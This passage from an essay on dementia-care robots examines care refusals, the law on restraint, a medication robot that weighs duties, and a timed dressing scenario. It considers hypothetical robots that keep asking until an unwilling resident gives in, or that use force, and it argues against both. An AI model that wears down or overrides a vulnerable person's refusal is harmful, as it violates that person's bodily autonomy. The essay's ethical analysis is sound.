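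A fall in aggression doesn't prove that more residents agreed to a wash, because some might have given up resisting. The lower discomfort scores make it more likely that residents had less to object to because warm towels are more pleasant than a cold shower room.

The towel bath looks promising for robots because a robot could stop safely after any stroke. The woman is covered and lying down throughout, and there is no soap to rinse off. No one has tried using a robot to give a towel bath to a person with dementia.

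The research team turned its methods into a training video, *Bathing Without a Battle*, and sent it to more than 15,000 American nursing homes. *Clean, Pleasant, Governed* (Morris, McCloskey and colleagues, 2026) criticises the video for treating cleanliness as a fixed goal and refusals as problems to get round. In one scene, a resident says she doesn't want a bath. The aide replies that it won't be a bath, just a "wash up", and the resident accepts. The video presents this as skilful.

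The aide in this scene may have tricked the resident or given her a real choice. Perhaps the resident dreaded the tub and was happy with a flannel, in which case the aide had listened to her. The difference depends on what the aide would have done if she had refused the wash-up as well. If the aide would have kept offering the same thing under new names until she agreed, the resident never had a choice. Morris and colleagues accept that some care may have to go ahead despite a refusal, but they want carers to be able to treat not washing someone as a legitimate outcome, and a robot needs that option too.

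Newer research lists more things to change before trying again. Backhouse, Killett and colleagues (2025), in *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals*, drew on 71 sources and interviewed 15 people, only one of whom had dementia. They concluded that people are more likely to accept care when they trust the carer and feel safe. Their recommendations include stopping when asked, leaving and coming back later, treating pain first, offering a strip wash instead of a shower, and sending a different carer.

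A robot could do most of this, such as coming back at ten, warming the flannel or waiting for a painkiller to work. Sending a different carer is harder when the robot is what frightens her, so the home needs a person who can take over. The evidence behind the list is uneven, since the reviewers rated few of their sources highly for rigour. Their interviewees disagreed about how much choice to offer as dementia advances. One husband thought you couldn't give people with dementia a choice at all, while a care-home worker thought there was always some way to give them back a little control.

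Refusals may be most common among the people developers are building these robots for. Backhouse, Killett and colleagues (2022), in *What are the factors associated with people with advanced dementia refusing assistance*, studied 130 people with advanced dementia and found fewer refusals among those who could do more for themselves. Carers get round refusals partly by knowing the person. Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals*, interviewed 12 care assistants and 20 family carers and found that this familiarity was central to how the carers coped.

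### When encouragement becomes pressure

For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, Zhong and Schmiedel questioned five care home residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders about a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk with them to the room. Every group except the residents stressed that the robot should try to motivate someone who refused to go before accepting the refusal.

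The staff and relatives saw getting a resident to therapy as a way of caring for her, and one therapist said that the team always tried to motivate residents at least twice. The same therapist doubted that a robot could tell when two more sentences might help and when there was no chance. All the groups, including the staff, agreed that the resident's decision should prevail in the end. The five residents did not ask for encouragement, but that doesn't mean they would object to it, and five is too few to show what residents in general want.

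A second reminder about therapy takes only a few seconds of a resident's time, but a second attempt to undress her frightens her more if she meant the first no. Repeated requests also make her answers less reliable as evidence of what she wants. Suppose she doesn't want to be dressed and has a 20% chance of giving in each time the robot asks. The chance that she has given in is 36% after two requests and 67% after five. The real figures would differ, since some people get more stubborn and others tire, but a robot that can keep asking indefinitely could get a yes from many unwilling people.

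Backhouse and colleagues found plenty of evidence that pressure can work. People with dementia may go along with care because they feel obliged when a carer coaxes, persists, gives orders or holds their hands. The researchers deliberately left pressure out of their model. Some interviewees found it unacceptable, while others would keep persuasion as a last resort because it is milder than drugs or restraint. They also warned that pressure might work once and make the person less trusting the next time.

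When a user refuses, a dressing robot might reasonably try only once more, after waiting perhaps twenty minutes and changing something that might have caused the refusal. If the user refuses again, a person should take over. If the user is wet or half undressed, a person should come after the first refusal.

### When the law lets a carer use force

In England and Wales, a carer who goes ahead against resistance must meet section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* as well as the ordinary rules about capacity and best interests. A carer restrains someone by using or threatening force to do something the person resists, or by restricting the person's freedom of movement, whether or not the person resists. The law protects the carer only if he reasonably believes the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and if it is proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. The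 official notes to the Act give the examples of pulling someone away from a road and putting a seat belt on a passenger.

This definition covers much more than holding someone down. A robot that keeps pulling on a sleeve while the woman pulls back is using force to do something she resists, even if the force is only 9 newtons. A robot parked so close to the bed that she cannot get up may be restricting her movement. Section 6 applies to acts that somebody intends as restraint, so it might not cover a carer who did not know that the robot would pull through resistance. A carer who raised the force limit because a resident "always struggles" could hardly claim not to have known this.

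According to the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, carers must use the minimum force for the shortest possible time, and must never use restraint just to do something more easily. 39 Essex Chambers (2025) advises professionals to depart from the code where later case law has overtaken it, but this part of the code follows the Act closely. Needing to get eight residents dressed before breakfast therefore does not justify force. The code's own example of appropriate restraint is restraining a man with learning disabilities who fights off a blood test that might reveal a treatable illness. Changing a soiled pad on broken skin could be comparable to that blood test, unlike putting on a cardigan.

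If the woman gave her daughter a lasting power of attorney that covers her care, and the daughter has decided against forced washing, carers generally cannot rely on section 5 to overrule the daughter. They may still act to prevent a serious deterioration in the woman's condition while they ask a court to decide.

Regular use of force can also change a resident's legal position. Kelly and colleagues quote the Supreme Court's 2026 view that using physical force or restraint when overruling a person's objections is likely to be a clear sign that she is confined. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, the justices also recognised that restraint can be overused and abused, and that someone can be deprived of liberty even in a domestic setting. A home that held a woman down for a wash every morning would therefore probably have to justify confining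 her as well as washing her.

### The harm of missing a wash and the harm of forcing one

Under section 6, whether force is justified depends on the harm it would prevent. Missing one ordinary wash does little harm. If refusals continue, a person can develop soreness and infections and suffer neglect, according to *Reducing refusals of care through improved personal care interactions*, and becoming unkempt can threaten her dignity. Urine and faeces do damage faster and can break down fragile skin within hours or days.

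Nurses who visit people at home often have to settle for providing less care. In *Autonomy conquers all*, one nurse described a patient with dementia who did not shower for months but later accepted help. The nurse remarked that "we cannot carry them into the shower". If a nurse had forced her to shower in the first week, the patient might never have let that nurse in again.

Forced care harms people immediately. The woman may be terrified, and a struggle can bruise her or strain a stiff shoulder. Forcing care can also make the next refusal more violent. The website for *Bathing Without a Battle*, which Morris and colleagues quote, describes ignored refusals escalating into resistance and then into combat. Care records tend to leave out some of this harm, because a nurse can measure a pressure sore more easily than a resident's dread of the morning. Morris and colleagues rightly complain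 that institutions take the value of intact skin for granted but treat control over one's body as negotiable.

The harm of leaving a wet pad on grows over hours, so there is usually time to fetch someone and try a gentler method, whereas forcing a change starts to harm her as soon as the robot takes hold of her.

### Robots that weigh a refusal against harm

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have programmed a robot to weigh a patient's refusal of medication against the harm that might follow. As they explain in Scientific American, the robot uses an ethical principle to decide how often to remind the patient to take the medication and when to notify an overseer, such as a doctor, that the patient has not taken it. It balances the good the medication would do, the harm of missing it, and the patient's right to decide.

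The balance between respecting a refusal and preventing harm shifts with time. If a patient refuses a tablet that she can safely take up to four hours late, the robot can accept her refusal and remind her again later. As the possible harm grows, it eventually outweighs her wish to be left alone, and the robot contacts the doctor. Missing a vitamin pill might never do enough harm to justify contacting the doctor.

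Slides from a talk by the Andersons (Internet2, 2017) show a later version with seven duties. Each possible action gets a whole number for each duty, which is negative if the action goes against that duty. For respecting autonomy, reminding the patient scores 0, warning her −1 and notifying someone −2.

This is a sensible way to decide when to make a phone call. The robot's most drastic action is to report the patient, so a badly chosen number means she loses some privacy. The same arithmetic would be dangerous in a washing robot. Suppose a designer added forced washing to the list of actions and scored it −3 for autonomy, then scored leaving her in a soiled pad −4 for harm. Force would get the better total, even though both numbers were guesses. Leaving force off the list would be safer, because the estimate of harm would then affect only how urgently the robot calls someone.

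Potential users also see safety as the main reason for a robot to go against someone's wishes. For *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, Draper and Sorell (2017) held 21 focus groups with 123 older people, informal carers and professional carers in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Zhong and Schmiedel report that the participants put autonomy ahead of the other values, except where safety was at risk. The participants were discussing robots that support older people at home, so their answers do not show that they would let a robot hold someone down.

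People can also disagree about what counts as a safety risk. Zhong and Schmiedel describe another study that asked medical staff and caregivers about a camera that monitors an older person's bathroom for falls. When the person asked it to stop filming, the medical staff were inclined to respect the request, but the caregivers thought they needed to keep watching to do their job.

In experiments at the University of Helsinki, reported by Medical Xpress (2022), about 2,150 people read stories in which a doctor ordered a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Some read about a human nurse and others about an advanced robot. Readers found forced medication less acceptable when the robot did it, and they preferred nurses, human or robot, who respected the patient's refusal. The patients were fictional, and public opinion does not settle what is right. But a care home that let a robot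 use force could expect families to object, even where they would have forgiven a human nurse.

### Whether a robot should ever use force

The case for letting a robot go ahead after a refusal is clearest when care is urgent and staff are few. For example, one carer may be looking after thirty residents at three in the morning, while a woman lies in a soiled pad on skin that is already sore and hits out at anything that comes near her. Two exhausted carers might hurt her more than a robot, which would not lose its temper, could keep to an exact force limit and would record what it did.

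These advantages are real, but they all concern how to apply force, and deciding whether to apply it at all is harder. Someone has to judge at that moment that force is necessary, that nothing gentler would work and that the harm is serious enough to justify it. A robot that cannot tell fear from a sore shoulder cannot make these judgements. It would also have to push harder the more a person resisted, so the most frightened people would be treated the most roughly. They could not appeal to a robot as they could to a carer, and they might not even know what was holding them.

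A care home that is short of staff would also have an obvious use for a robot that can overcome resistance, and its night shift could come to rely on a setting meant for one emergency a year. If only one carer is on duty for thirty people, the home needs a second carer rather than a robot that overrides refusals.

A robot used for intimate care should probably have no mode for overcoming a user's resistance. It may have to hold on briefly when letting go would injure her, for example if she pushes it away while it is supporting her weight. It should then lower her to the bed and release her, and never use the hold to finish the task. Where restraint is lawful and unavoidable, people should do it, with the robot out of the way.

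One objection is that some people would rather be held by a machine than by a stranger or their own son. If a woman gave that instruction while lucid, it deserves serious consideration. Perhaps a carer who had judged the restraint necessary could control a simple device directly and stop it at any moment. But nobody seems to have tested whether a frightened person finds this any better than being held by a person, and until someone does, the usual rule should apply to her too.

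### From nine o'clock to eleven

The timing of a refusal matters as much as its strength. For example, at 9:00 the woman is sitting on her bed, lucid, in a dry nightdress. The robot shows her a blouse, explains what it will do and asks whether to start or wait. She says, "Go on, then." She answers at her usual speed and can say what the robot will help her with, so it begins. It puts a warm towel round her, takes off the nightdress underneath and guides her right arm into its sleeve.

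At 9:04, with her right arm dressed and the left sleeve just over her fingers, she pulls her left hand away. The robot opens its gripper at once. The blouse drops behind her, and the towel still covers her chest. The robot draws its arm back to where she can see it and tells her it has stopped. She isn't trapped, but she will soon be cold, so it calls a carer straight away. It asks once whether anything hurts.

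At 9:05 she stares at the robot and asks who let that thing in. She already withdrew her 9:00 agreement by pulling away, and her confusion is a reason not to ask for a new one. The robot tells her in one sentence that it helps with dressing and that someone is coming. It doesn't quiz her about the date or offer her the sleeve again.

The carer arrives at 9:08, says hello and wraps a dressing gown round the woman. She asks about the shoulder and tries to find out whether the woman can decide about the blouse. Suppose the woman can't. She is now dry, warm and covered, so force would not prevent any harm, and section 6 gives the carer no grounds for it. The carer makes her a cup of tea and offers the blouse again at half past nine. The woman turns away, so she stays in the dressing gown.

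The five views would direct the carer and the robot differently at several of these moments.

| View | 9:00, she agrees | 9:04, she pulls away | 9:05, she does not know the robot | 11:00, she is lucid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity test | Her yes counts if she can make this decision | Her no is final if she can still decide | If she cannot decide, a carer acts in her best interests | Her decision is final again |
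| Supported decision | Show her the blouse and help her choose | Stop and find out what she means | Bring someone she trusts; look for the best reading of what she wants | Ask what help she would like next time |
| Assent and dissent | Go on while she shows that she is willing | Stop, whatever her capacity | Do nothing more without a new sign of agreement | Ask again and watch her response |
| Earlier instructions | Do only what her instructions allow | Do what she said a pull should mean | Follow her instructions for confused periods | She can keep or change them |
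| Human judgement | A carer confirms that she agrees | The robot stops and a carer comes | The carer decides what happens next | The carer explains what was done and why |

Supporters of the different views would mostly agree that the robot should stop at 9:04. They would disagree if she had once written "dress me even if I fight it", because a strict defender of earlier instructions would have the robot continue. In English law, though, that instruction would not make force necessary when a dressing gown will keep her warm.

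The disagreement is wider at 9:05. Someone who relies on present dissent would leave her alone until she showed she was willing. A carer acting in her best interests could try again sooner, and her daughter might argue that her mother has always hated sitting about undressed. A soiled pad would make the choice much harder. The carer would still start with gentler methods, such as a painkiller, a colleague the woman likes or a wash under a warm towel. If the woman kept refusing and her skin was already breaking down, staff might have to restrain her briefly, and only the strictest versions of the assent and support views would forbid it.

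At 11:00 she is lucid again, and the carer tells her what happened. If she explains that her shoulder hurt, that should go in the robot's record, because "refused blouse" would mislead whoever reads it tomorrow. If she wants to get dressed now, the robot asks for her consent again. She may be angry that nobody dressed her before her sister came at ten and found her in a dressing gown. Her anger would be a good reason to ask whether she would like a carer to dress her from the start the next time she has a visitor, but it would not show that the robot should have kept pulling at 9:04.
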